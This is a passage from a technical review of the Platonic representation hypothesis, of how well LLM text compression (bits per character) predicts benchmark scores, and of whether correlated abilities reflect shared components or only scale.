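$$\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\, 0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. In 204 pairings of image and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on an overall geometry, and they describe this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

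Huh and colleagues partly anticipated this result in the original paper. They report that CKA showed only a very weak trend in their early attempts. They chose neighbour overlap because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. They found the shortest set of links connecting all the inputs in each model, then counted the links that each pair of models shared. This overlap also rose with model size in the same 204 pairings. When they gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed, the scores fell and the trend with size flattened,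 for both neighbours and connecting links. A stricter rule inevitably lowers scores, so the flattening is more informative.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) find weaknesses in both studies. The shortest connecting set always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that the models shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats a local one. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself reverse a trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The corrected trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair. These results leave open whether the overall geometry converges.

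Different training methods could also cause networks to share neighbours but not distances. Shi and colleagues prove this in a simplified model for two standard ways of learning from pairs. With a suitable setting, one method learns a squared distance of $D$ where the other learns $2(1-e^{-D})$. Squared distances of 0.5 and 2 under the first method then become 0.79 and 1.73 under the second. Their order is the same, but the larger is about twice the smaller instead of four times. Two networks can therefore have learned the same relations even if their distances differ.

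### Larger collections and newer models

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains just one other car, any sensible image or language model will place it among a car's nearest neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same 1,024 test items but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million. For DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion parameters, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more items to search, the image model might match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make.

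When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection, or 150,000 items out of 15 million, the overlap was about the same as in the small collection. The models match on broad categories but not on details. Shi and colleagues point out that keeping $k$ at ten while the collection grows makes the test finer, which explains at least part of the fall. It can't explain all of it, because pairs of language models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

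The trend with capability also depends on how many items are compared. Among a million items, better language models no longer shared more of their ten nearest neighbours with DINOv2, though the trend returned for the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues then tested recent language models on the original 1,024 items. When capability was measured by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the old trend line predicted the models' similarity to DINOv2 worse than guessing the average would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to text prediction. They kept DINOv2 as the image model throughout, so better image models might raise the scores, although similarity levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

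Huh and colleagues suggested that missing information might limit the match between image and language models, and found that longer captions improved it. Koepke and colleagues confirmed the improvement but found that it stopped at 100 to 250 words, when the similarity was still well below that between two image models. They also found that overlap falls when each picture has several valid captions, and they treat this as a flaw in the measure.

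Comparisons between language models matter more for explaining their abilities than comparisons with image models do. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of pictures from the same category, such as one breed of dog, and ranked the pairs of captions by distance. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 between model families, which is much stronger evidence of convergence than 0.16. But these models have similar designs and presumably trained on much of the same web text, which alone could explain the match. Captions of photographs are also weak evidence of how the models represent code or proofs.

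### Why the same tasks can leave different representations

The argument from many tasks has a gap that a small example makes visible. Suppose a network computes features $h(x)$ and then produces its output with a matrix of weights $W$. For any invertible matrix $V$,

$$W h(x) = (WV^{-1})(V h(x)),$$

so a network with the features $Vh(x)$ can give exactly the same outputs. Let three inputs have the features (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The nearest neighbour of the first is the second. If we double the first feature and halve the weights that use it, the second input moves to (6, 0), and the nearest neighbour of the first is now the third. Every output is unchanged. Adding more tasks of this kind doesn't help, because each one can adjust its own weights to either set of features.

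Shi and colleagues study this in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that learns to reconstruct its input. With idealised gradient descent, the final features depend on the random starting parameters, and two runs almost never reach the same geometry, however much data they use. If the training objective also penalises large parameters, all the best solutions have the same geometry. In this model, a preference among equally accurate solutions produces the shared geometry, which supports the simplicity argument over the argument from many tasks. However, penalising large parameters is not the same as penalising description length. And when Shi and colleagues trained networks that did not meet their theorem's assumptions, several of its predictions failed.

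The example also shows why "same" needs a definition. If representations count as the same whenever an invertible change of features relates them, the hypothesis is almost trivial on small samples, because a linear map can usually turn a representation with 4,096 units into any other on 1,024 inputs. If distances must match exactly, hardly any two models will count as having the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters say which differences count.

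### Similar networks need not share parts between abilities

Two networks can score as perfectly similar and still be organised differently. Suppose one network stores every feature once and another stores every feature twice. All distances in the second are $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, so each input has the same neighbours in both. Neighbour overlap and CKA are both exactly 1, so neither measure detects the duplicates.

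Two networks could also represent every program and every proof identically even if neither uses any component for both subjects. For example, each might use half of its units only for code and the other half only for proofs. An image model and a language model could score low on similarity to each other even if each relies heavily on components shared across its own abilities, because those components differ between the two models.

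*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection. Showing that models have similar internal structures is not enough, and a stronger version of the hypothesis may require analysing how models use those structures in tasks. The similarity between separately trained language models still suggests that common pressures shaped them, whether from the data, the designs or a preference for simple solutions. But researchers have to study coding and mathematics within one network to learn whether both abilities depend on the same parts.

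## How closely text compression tracks benchmark scores

The best-known evidence that compression and ability are correlated comes from comparing finished models. Researchers measure how many bits each model needs to encode some text, test the model on benchmarks, and check whether the better compressors score higher. Huang and colleagues did this in 2024 with models from many developers. Earlier studies had compared models from a single series, or snapshots of one model during training, so the models shared a design, a tokenizer and training data.

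### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

Of the 31 models, 19 were general-purpose, nine specialised in code and three in mathematics. Huang and colleagues tested the specialised models only on benchmarks in their own subject. They chose 131 million characters of web pages for knowledge and common sense, 98 million characters of Python code for coding, and 101 million characters of mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. All of the text dated from June to October 2023, the newest available to them, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

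"Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly" tested only base models, because post-training makes a model worse at predicting arbitrary text. It also limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context, because a longer context helps a model compress long documents but gives it no advantage on benchmarks with short questions.

In the table, the typical error is the root-mean-square distance between the models' scores and the best straight line through them.

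| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with BPC | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation | −0.881 | 1.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | −0.913 | 2.3 |
| NaturalQuestions | Factual questions | −0.925 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | −0.951 | 2.2 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | −0.890 | 2.1 |
| Average for knowledge and common sense | | −0.935 | 1.9 |
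| HumanEval | Short Python functions | −0.903 | 5.0 |
| MBPP | Basic Python problems | −0.916 | 5.5 |
| DS-1000 | Data-science code | −0.946 | 3.2 |
| Average for coding | | −0.937 | 4.0 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | −0.922 | 6.8 |
| MATH | Competition problems | −0.899 | 3.3 |
| SAT-Math | University entrance questions | −0.933 | 4.4 |
| MMLU-Math | The mathematics part of MMLU | −0.916 | 2.2 |
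| Average for mathematics | | −0.953 | 3.1 |

The correlations are negative because a better compressor needs fewer bits. For the average of all 12 benchmarks, the correlation is −0.93 and the typical error is 3.1 points. Only the general-purpose models were tested on every benchmark, so these figures cover at most 19 models from nine families.

Small differences in BPC correspond to large differences in scores. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compresses the mathematics papers to 0.500 BPC and averages 21.3 on the mathematics benchmarks. The 70-billion-parameter version compresses them to 0.429 BPC and averages 40.4. Across the models in the mathematics fit, each 0.01 reduction in BPC corresponds to an increase of about 2.5 points.

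Researchers can measure BPC precisely enough to detect such differences. When Huang and colleagues drew three samples of web text, a model's BPC typically varied by only 0.002, and the correlation with benchmark scores stopped improving once the sample reached about 3 million characters. Benchmark scores are noisier, since rewording a prompt can change a score by several points. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that errors of about two points are no larger than this noise would produce. That seems reasonable for the knowledge benchmarks, but less so for GSM8K, where the typical error is 6.8.

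### Two ways to ask a multiple-choice question

The correlation for MMLU depends on an unusual way of scoring it. Normally, a model sees a question with four options and picks a letter from A to D. Huang and colleagues showed the models only the question and took the option with the most probable text, adjusted for length, as the answer. They did this because some developers include multiple-choice questions in their training data. In one case, including them raised scores on multiple-choice tests by more than 10 points without improving answers to open-ended questions.

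The paper reports a much weaker relationship with the usual format. Its tables of individual scores give a correlation of about −0.66, compared with −0.89 for the paper's own format. Yi-6B scores 18.2 points higher when the answer options are shown, while the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which compresses web text better, scores only 2.3 points higher. Falcon-7B drops by 14.3 points to 27.7, barely above the 25 expected from guessing.

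Whether −0.89 or −0.66 is the better figure depends on what MMLU should measure. If picking a letter is only a test-taking skill, the unusual format is fairer. But people also want models to read several options and choose between them, and BPC on web pages doesn't track that ability closely.

The unusual format also makes the benchmark more like the compression measure, because both come directly from the probabilities the model gives to text. The same is true of HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Math. But this similarity can't be the main reason for the correlations, because the models had to write out their answers on the other eight benchmarks, and those scores track BPC at least as closely.

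### Models far from the line

Three models from Alibaba's Qwen series scored well above the line in mathematics, and Huang and colleagues left them out of the fit. They suspected that these models had been trained on the benchmarks, and tested this by looking at the 20% of tokens in each problem to which a model gives the lowest probability. If the problem is new to the model, some of these tokens should have very low probabilities. Far fewer did for the Qwen models than for the other models in the GSM8K and MATH training problems and the MATH test problems.

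The scores in the paper's tables put the Qwen models about 9, 12 and 15 points above the line. With them included, the correlation for mathematics would be about −0.89 instead of −0.953. The exclusion seems justified, because leaked questions can raise scores. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which leaked questions inflated accuracy by 7% to 14% on benchmarks such as MMLU, even without the answers.

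DeepSeek-Coder's three models also scored above the line, by about 4 to 8 points, but Huang and colleagues kept them in. They suspect that the developer trained these models on private data resembling HumanEval and MBPP, but say they cannot reliably check this. The smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, averages 32.0 on the coding benchmarks, while Falcon-40B, which compresses Python almost equally well, averages 20.7.

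Some models also fall well below the line. In Huang and colleagues' coding results, Jamba, which has a different architecture from most of the others, scores about 8 points lower than its compression predicts. That is twice the typical error, although they say Jamba fits the pattern well.

A model trained for the test looks the same on a plot of benchmark scores against compression as a model that uses its knowledge unusually well. Checks for leaked questions can sometimes tell them apart, but they can't detect training on similar questions that a developer wrote privately. Removing every model above the trend line would make the relationship look stronger than it is.

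### The text has to match the benchmark

Huang and colleagues also compared benchmark scores with how well models compressed text of a kind that didn't match the benchmark, and found much weaker relationships. They show these results only as plots, but their tables let us compare the same models on both kinds of text.

| Benchmarks | Text compressed | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 16 | −0.97 |
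| Mathematics | Web pages | 16 | −0.79 |
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 19 | −0.94 |
| Knowledge and common sense | Python code | 19 | −0.83 |

The 16 models are the general-purpose ones, excluding Qwen. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so compression of mathematics papers accounts for about 93% of the variation in the models' mathematics scores, and compression of web pages accounts for about 63%.

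Compression also tracks other benchmarks more closely when the text resembles the benchmark's subject matter. Compression of textbooks tracks MMLU better than compression of web pages (correlations of −0.930 and −0.890). Huang and colleagues also had models solve GSM8K problems by writing short programs, which takes both mathematics and coding. Compression of a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers predicted those scores better than compression of either kind of text alone.

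The high correlations are therefore weaker evidence for the compression argument than they first appear. They show that models that predict mathematical text well tend to do well at mathematics, and likewise for code. That could be true even if mathematical and coding ability had nothing in common. The mismatched comparisons, which pair compression of one kind of text with benchmarks in another area, are more relevant to shared abilities. Compression of Python code still predicts trivia and common sense scores fairly well, so something connects these areas. But it predicts them less well than compression of web pages does, so one general ability can't explain all the results. The connection could also come from model size, since larger models tend to be better at every kind of text.

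### A straight line or a curve

The coding benchmarks in the original comparison covered only Python and mostly required short pieces of new code. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, reported that several newer code models showed no clear relationship between BPC and scores on this kind of test. They suspected a problem with the tests, because base models often give answers in the wrong format or write a placeholder such as "pass" instead of code.

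They therefore combined nine existing benchmarks into a broader one, OmniCodeBench. It covers writing code, repairing it, explaining it and reasoning about what it does, in many programming languages, and weights the four tasks equally. To measure compression, they collected 17 million characters of code in nine languages from projects that appeared on GitHub between May and November 2024.

Before testing the models, the researchers also trained each one briefly on up to 4,995 examples in the benchmarks' answer format. The examples came from sources the models had probably already seen in pretraining, and training stopped when only 1% of a model's answers to a set of simple problems were empty. For StarCoder2-3B, a small model, empty answers fell from 136 to 1. After this training, some models moved up towards the common curve, while others moved down. The training is meant to teach only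 the format, but it included thousands of worked coding examples, so it may also have taught some models a little about coding.

With these changes, a clear relationship appeared, though Xuyang and colleagues found that BPC tracked the logarithm of the score rather than the score itself:

$$\log(\text{score}) = a - b \times \text{BPC},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The correlation was −0.956. Under this formula, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor, whereas on a straight line it adds the same number of points. In the made-up example below, a saving of 0.05 BPC either adds 10 points or multiplies the score by 1.5.

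| BPC | Score on a straight line | Score on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.35 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.30 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 67.5 |
| 0.20 | 60 | 101 |

The two predictions agree closely at first, so it takes a wide range of models to tell them apart. The last row shows that the curve can't continue indefinitely, because no model can score above 100. A straight line would also reach that limit, but later. Gains must eventually shrink as models approach a perfect score.

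Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier linear result was one end of this curve. The data from Huang and colleagues aren't enough to tell, because across their 28 models with coding scores, BPC correlates almost equally with the average score (−0.937) and with its logarithm (−0.940).

Xuyang and colleagues justify using the logarithm by comparing typical errors of 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for the straight line. These figures seem to be in different units. The first measures error in the logarithm of the score, and the second appears to measure error in the score itself, on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.115 would be 11.5 points. If the logarithms are natural, an error of 0.057 is about 6% of the score, or 2.3 points for a model that scores 40. If they are base 10, it is about 14%, or 5.6 points. The curve therefore probably fits better, but the published figures don't show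 by how much.

The relationship was also weaker for single tasks than for the average. Scores for code repair scattered the most, perhaps because the test had only a few, hard problems. Scores in SQL, a language for querying databases, followed compression less closely than scores in Python. Scores on McEval, a multilingual benchmark, hardly followed the curve because some models filled their answers with repetition and meaningless characters. OpenCoder's 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion version on McEval, solely because of its results in C and C++. A close fit for the average can therefore hide large differences in what individual models can do.

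### Eighty models and the text of July 2026

The models in both comparisons are now old. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) tested 80 base models, including recent ones such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on text published in July 2026. They collected 500 samples in each of 14 categories, from fiction and news to physics papers and C++ code. Because the text is new, the models are unlikely to have seen it, though Tan and colleagues can't rule out that some of it circulated earlier or entered a model's training data. They plan to replace the text regularly.

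They measured each model's compression rate and fitted a curve to its relationship with model size. For a model with $P$ billion parameters, the curve is

$$\text{compression rate} = 3.200\,P^{-0.290} + 5.328.$$

| Parameters | Compression rate on the curve |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 11.6% |
| 1 billion | 8.5% |
| 10 billion | 7.0% |
| 36 billion | 6.5% |
| 100 billion (beyond the data) | 6.2% |

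The first tenfold increase in model size in the table lowers the compression ratio by 3.1 percentage points, and the next lowers it by 1.5. The curve accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models, which is a lot for models from so many developers. The rest reflects differences in data, design and training. For example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 averages 6.98% across the 14 categories, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, released in 2023, averages 7.23%.

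The constant 5.328 is the rate that the curve approaches as models grow without limit, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the lowest possible rate. When Tan and colleagues fitted the curve to only the 20 models that compressed text better than every other model of the same size or smaller, the constant fell to 5.016. It could fall again as developers improve their methods. As models grow, compression improves fastest on code and slowest on fiction. On encyclopedia articles in languages other than English, size accounts for only 59% of the variation. Developers differ in how much of this text they use, which may explain the rest.

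Tan and colleagues then gave all 80 models MMLU in the usual format, with the answer as a letter from A to D. They compared accuracy with compression of scientific papers and code using a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. It would be −1 if compression and accuracy ranked the models in the same order from best to worst. The correlation was −0.884 (95% confidence interval −0.942 to −0.783), or −0.871 when they used all 14 categories.

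This correlation is much stronger than in the older data. The rank correlation for the 19 general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues tested, using the same format, is about −0.65. The newer correlation is probably stronger partly because the models vary more in size. The largest has roughly 270 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with 12 times in the older set. When models differ greatly in size, their order on most tests is easy to predict. Multiple-choice questions may also have become common enough in training data that the format no longer gives a few developers an advantage.

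The confidence interval is probably too narrow. Tan and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly drawing random sets of models from the 80, which treats each model as independent evidence. But 17 of the 80 come from the Qwen series, and models from one developer share much of their data and methods.

The comparison also leaves out the models that most people use. All 80 models are base models with openly available parameters, and the largest has 36.2 billion. Developers of leading commercial models do not usually release the base versions or the full probabilities needed to measure compression. Nobody outside those companies can check whether the relationship holds for those models, and the curve for smaller models is weak evidence either way. MMLU is also the only benchmark in the study, so the study provides no evidence about long tasks or writing working code.

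Which of two models compresses text better can depend on the length of the context. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with RWKV7-7.2B on long scientific papers. RWKV7-7.2B is a recurrent model, which carries forward a fixed-size summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. It compressed better than Qwen3-8B by 0.07 percentage points between the first and second kilobyte of a document, but worse by 0.37 points between 16 and 32 kilobytes. A comparison limited to 1,900 tokens would miss most of this difference, which probably matters for tasks with long documents.

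### When the tokenizer decides the result

Not every measure that uses compression is a measure of how well a model predicts. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, propose one that also takes computing cost into account:

$$\text{information capacity} = \frac{T - H + b}{\log_2 F}.$$

Here $T$ is the average size of a token's text in bits, $H$ is the prediction loss, and $F$ is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per token. Yuan and colleagues chose the constant $b$ so that models of different sizes in one series would get nearly the same value. For their main collection of text, $b$ is −24.

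| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text per token, in bits | 33.80 | 32.84 |
| Prediction loss, in bits | 2.868 | 2.822 |
| Compression rate | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| Operations per token, in billions | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| Information capacity | 0.205 | 0.178 |

The two models compress the text almost equally well, but Qwen3's information capacity is 15% higher, mainly because its tokenizer puts about 3% more text into each token. Subtracting 24 makes a difference of less than one bit in $T$ a large part of what remains. Yuan and colleagues report that information capacity has a correlation above 0.98 with the amount of text per token. This correlation may make the measure useful for estimating the cost of running a model, since fewer tokens mean less computation, but it also makes the measure a poor test of whether better prediction goes with greater ability.

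They plot MMLU scores against information capacity for models that activate 7 to 12 billion parameters per token. They describe the relationship as strongest for English text, but give no correlation coefficient. Their other evidence is a few examples. Gemma 3 has by far the lowest information capacity on code of the four series they mention, and its 12-billion-parameter model scores 25.7 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, while smaller models from the other three series score between 57.0 and 61.6. Three models also rank in the same order on a Chinese examination benchmark as they do in information capacity on Chinese text. These examples agree with the finding that the text and benchmark should match, but there are too few to measure how close the relationship is.

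The compression rate avoids most of this problem because it divides by the size of the original text. After allowing for model size, Tan and colleagues found little connection between compression and the amount of text per token in most categories. The main exception was encyclopedia articles in languages other than English, where models with longer tokens compressed noticeably better.

### Equal compression, unequal scores

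Even with a well-chosen measure, two models that compress a text equally well can differ in what they can do, as Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 for models with equal loss. The mathematics results from Huang and colleagues contain a clear example.

| Model | BPC on mathematics papers | GSM8K | MATH | SAT-Math | MMLU-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | 0.431 | 31.7 | 14.9 | 52.7 | 39.6 |
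| Llama 2 70B | 0.429 | 50.4 | 12.4 | 50.9 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 0.430 | 56.0 | 16.6 | 54.1 | 50.1 |

Llemma, a small model specialised in mathematics, predicts mathematics papers as well as two general models about ten times its size, and roughly matches them on competition problems and entrance questions. But it is 19 to 24 points behind them on GSM8K. The GSM8K problems involve everyday matters such as shopping and sharing, so solving them may depend on general knowledge and language skills that hardly affect the prediction of mathematics papers. If so, models with equal BPC can have different mixtures of skills, and each benchmark depends on a different part of the mixture.

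Training data can also change scores while barely changing compression. ByteDance released two versions of its Seed-OSS base model, one trained with artificial examples of instructions and answers and one without. Yuan and colleagues found almost identical information capacity for the two, 0.17628 with the examples and 0.17633 without. Because the two versions have the same size and design, this difference is only about 0.002 bits per token. The version with the examples still did better on some benchmarks, which is possible because a skill that improves predictions on only a few tokens barely changes the average loss.

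Post-training moves the two measures in opposite directions. The post-trained version of Seed-OSS has an information capacity of 0.160. If it uses the same tokenizer and amount of computation as the base model, it needs about 3.2 bits per token, compared with 2.6 for the base model. It looks much weaker when measured by compression, although developers post-train models to make them more useful. Yuan and colleagues found similar losses in other series, and larger ones in recent models with more elaborate post-training. The relationship between BPC and scores therefore applies to base models, and a single line can't fit both base and post-trained models.

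### Predicting scores before training

Developers would like to know how good a model will be before they pay to train it. They can forecast the loss quite accurately. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. An older formula, from the work on Chinchilla, assumes that extra text helps models of every size in the same way:

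$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training text and the other letters are constants. Their own formula replaces $B$ and $\beta$ with quantities that change with the model's size. They fitted it to small training runs and used it to forecast the BPC of larger ones. For a model with 25.1 billion parameters, the forecast was off by 0.47%. The average error over all such tests was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the older formula.

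Forecasting the benchmark score requires another, less certain step. At 0.43 BPC, an error of 0.5% is about 0.002 BPC, which corresponds to about half a point on the line for the mathematics benchmarks, but models typically lie 3.1 points from that line. Models that one developer trains on similar data would probably lie closer to a common line than models from many developers, so the forecast could be better within a single series. Even then, a change in the training data could shift the scores in a way that could not be predicted from the loss, as the instruction examples in Seed-OSS did.

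Huang and colleagues also caution that their result may not apply to abilities that a model does not yet have. Small models that solve no competition problems all score zero even if their losses differ, so a line through their scores would be flat. The relationship is most useful for ranking base models that already have some of the ability in question, when compression is measured on text that resembles the tasks.

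## Whether correlated scores show shared structure or only shared scale

Models that compress Python code well also tend to score well on trivia, although Python code contains little trivia. Under the compression argument, this happens because the two abilities share components. A simpler explanation is scale, which means a model's size, the amount of text it trained on and the computing power used to train it. Developers usually increase all three together, and the resulting model is better at nearly everything. The 19 general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues tested range from 6 billion to 72 billion parameters, so scale could account for much of the correlation between their scores.

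### Two networks with nothing in common

Consider again a developer who trains one network on code and another on history and sells them as a single package. Suppose many developers sell such packages, some small and some large, and always enlarge both networks together. A package's two scores are then

$$\text{code} = S + U, \qquad \text{history} = S + V,$$

where $S$ is the effect of scale, and $U$ and $V$ are the effects of causes that touch only one network, such as the quality of its own training text. Let the three be independent, with variance 9 for $S$ and 1 for each of $U$ and $V$. Each score then has variance 10. The covariance of the scores is 9, because $S$ is all they have in common, so their correlation is

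$$\frac{9}{\sqrt{10 \times 10}} = 0.9.$$

The networks share no parameters, yet their scores correlate as strongly as scores on many real benchmarks do. Subtracting $S$ from both scores leaves only $U$ and $V$, which are uncorrelated.

Nobody can subtract $S$ exactly with real models, so researchers usually remove the effect of parameter count instead. Suppose parameter count contributes 6 of the 9 units of variance, and the amount of training text independently contributes the other 3. Removing parameter count leaves a covariance of 3 and a variance of 4 in each score, so the residual correlation is 0.75 even though the networks share nothing. A positive residual correlation can therefore come from the part of scale that the researchers did not measure.

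Controlling for scale can also hide components that are shared. Suppose the developers instead sell single networks, each with one component that serves both subjects and improves as the network grows. $S$ is now the effect of that component, but the numbers are the same, and the residual correlation is again zero. A zero means only that models with better code scores than their scale predicts do not also tend to have better history scores than it predicts.

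Scale also raises some abilities more than others. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of model size explains 81% of the variation in factual recall, but only about 50% of the variation in linguistic competence. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different skills benefit from different ways of dividing computing power. Researchers therefore have to estimate the effect of scale separately for each ability, and parameter count will be a better stand-in for scale with some abilities than others.

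### Compression of five types of text

Tan and colleagues' tests of 80 base models on new text allow a similar comparison without benchmarks. They grouped their 14 categories of text into five types: scientific papers, code, encyclopedia articles, news and fiction. Models that compressed one type well also compressed the others well, with correlations from 0.803 to 0.969. After a correction for general quality or size, the remaining correlations were far less uniform.

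| Types of text | Residual correlation |
|---|---|
| Scientific papers and code | 0.838 |
| News and fiction | 0.812 |
| Encyclopedia with news or fiction | 0.484 to 0.550 |
| Encyclopedia with scientific papers or code | 0.315 to 0.412 |
| Code and news | −0.015 |

It isn't clear from the paper what the correction was. The text says that the researchers fitted each type's compression rate against the overall rate, while the figure caption says they fitted it against the logarithm of parameter count. This matters because the overall rate is an average that includes the type itself. A model that beats its own average on one type has to fall below it on another, which biases the residual correlations downwards. For example, if five residuals always add up to zero and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their sum is

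$$5\sigma^2 + 20\sigma^2\bar{r} = 0,$$

so their average correlation $\bar{r}$ is −0.25, even if the five types have no special relation to one another.

The caption is probably right. If the residuals came from a straight-line fit against the average, those for encyclopedia articles would have to correlate negatively with at least one other type, and all four correlations are clearly positive. (The rule is exact only for ordinary correlations and these are rank correlations, but that could hardly explain so large a departure.)

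The published curves for compression against size also fit the caption. They account for a share $R_a^2$ of the variation between models on one type of text and $R_b^2$ on another. If size affects both types in nearly the same way, and $r_{\text{res}}$ is the residual correlation, the raw correlation should be about

$$R_a R_b + r_{\text{res}}\sqrt{(1-R_a^2)(1-R_b^2)}.$$

| Types of text | From size alone | Size and residuals | Reported raw correlation |
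|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and code | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.969 |
| News and fiction | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.963 |
| Code and news | 0.85 | 0.85 | between 0.803 and 0.963 |

So size alone would produce most of each raw correlation, even the strongest. Code and news scores come close to the two-network example, with a raw correlation of about 0.85 and almost no correlation after the effect of size is removed.

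The residuals suggest at least two groups of abilities beyond general quality, one for technical text and one for everyday prose, with encyclopedia articles in between. Shared components could explain the groups, since code and scientific papers both define names and use them precisely, but training data could explain them equally well. A developer who wants a model for technical work will probably collect more code and scientific papers, and the model will then improve on both even if it learns them separately.

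The mix of training data could also hide a link between code and news. If a developer trains on a fixed number of tokens, adding code means removing something else, perhaps news. On its own, this trade-off would make the residual correlation negative, so a correlation near zero might reflect a small benefit from shared components offset by a small loss from the removed text.

### Two models of equal size and equal average

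Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B have almost the same number of parameters, and their average compression rates across all 14 categories are almost identical.

| Text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 9.89% | 10.21% |
| News | 8.01% | 8.61% |
| English encyclopedia | 7.66% | 8.19% |
| Mathematics papers | 6.36% | 6.15% |
| Python code | 5.08% | 4.74% |
| Average of 14 categories | 6.79% | 6.80% |

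Llama and Qwen3 have matching averages, so a lead in one category must be offset by a deficit in another. How the leads are grouped is more informative. Llama compresses fiction, news and both kinds of encyclopedia text better, while Qwen3 is ahead in all five code categories. They split the scientific papers, with Qwen3 ahead in three categories and Llama slightly ahead in biology and physics.

We can express these leads as differences in size by using the curves that Tan and colleagues fitted for each category. On news, Llama does as well as a typical model with 21 billion parameters, and Qwen3 does as well as one with 6 billion. On Python, Llama matches a typical model of its own size, and Qwen3 matches one with about 19 billion. So something other than size can help a model more than doubling its parameters would in one subject, and not help at all in another. Differences in training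 data seem the most likely cause, though the models also differ in other ways.

### What a general factor can show

Factor analysis is a way to explain the correlations among many scores by a few hidden quantities. Principal component analysis, a simpler related method, computes a first component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. Psychologists have argued about such results since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single general ability to explain this. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern would arise if each test drew on many small processes and shared some of them with other tests.

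Language models' scores show a stronger general factor than people's do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In tests of people, the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60%.

But a large general factor doesn't require any sharing. If developers sold packages of five separate networks, and every pair of scores correlated at 0.9 because of scale, the first component would account for

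$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.9}{5} = 92\%$$

of the variation. The useful question is how much of the factor remains when researchers remove scale.

### Removing parameter count

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The scores covered 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and reasoning problems. Kearns fitted a separate curve for each task to predict a model's score from its parameter count, then correlated the residuals. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue, which measures how much variation the leading factor covers, fell from 11.70 to 9.34.

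Three quarters of the average correlation therefore remained. Kearns still concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale, although model size accounted for only 47% of the variation in that factor.

Kearns also argues that the general factor breaks up once the analysis includes model size, but the breakup seems to come from a correction for the limits on scores, which can't rise above 100% and rarely fall far below what guessing would give. In the standard analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. With the correction alone, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding model size to the corrected analysis barely changed these shares, to 41%, 36% and 14%.

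The surviving correlation may not come from shared components, because Kearns removed only parameter count. Two models with 8 billion parameters can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text. If these differences contributed about as much variance to each score as causes specific to that task, they would produce a residual correlation of about 0.48 on their own. All 19 tasks were also multiple-choice, so a model that had learned to handle that format would score higher on all of them. A shared skill at multiple choice would be much less interesting than a shared component for reasoning.

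### Which models are in the sample

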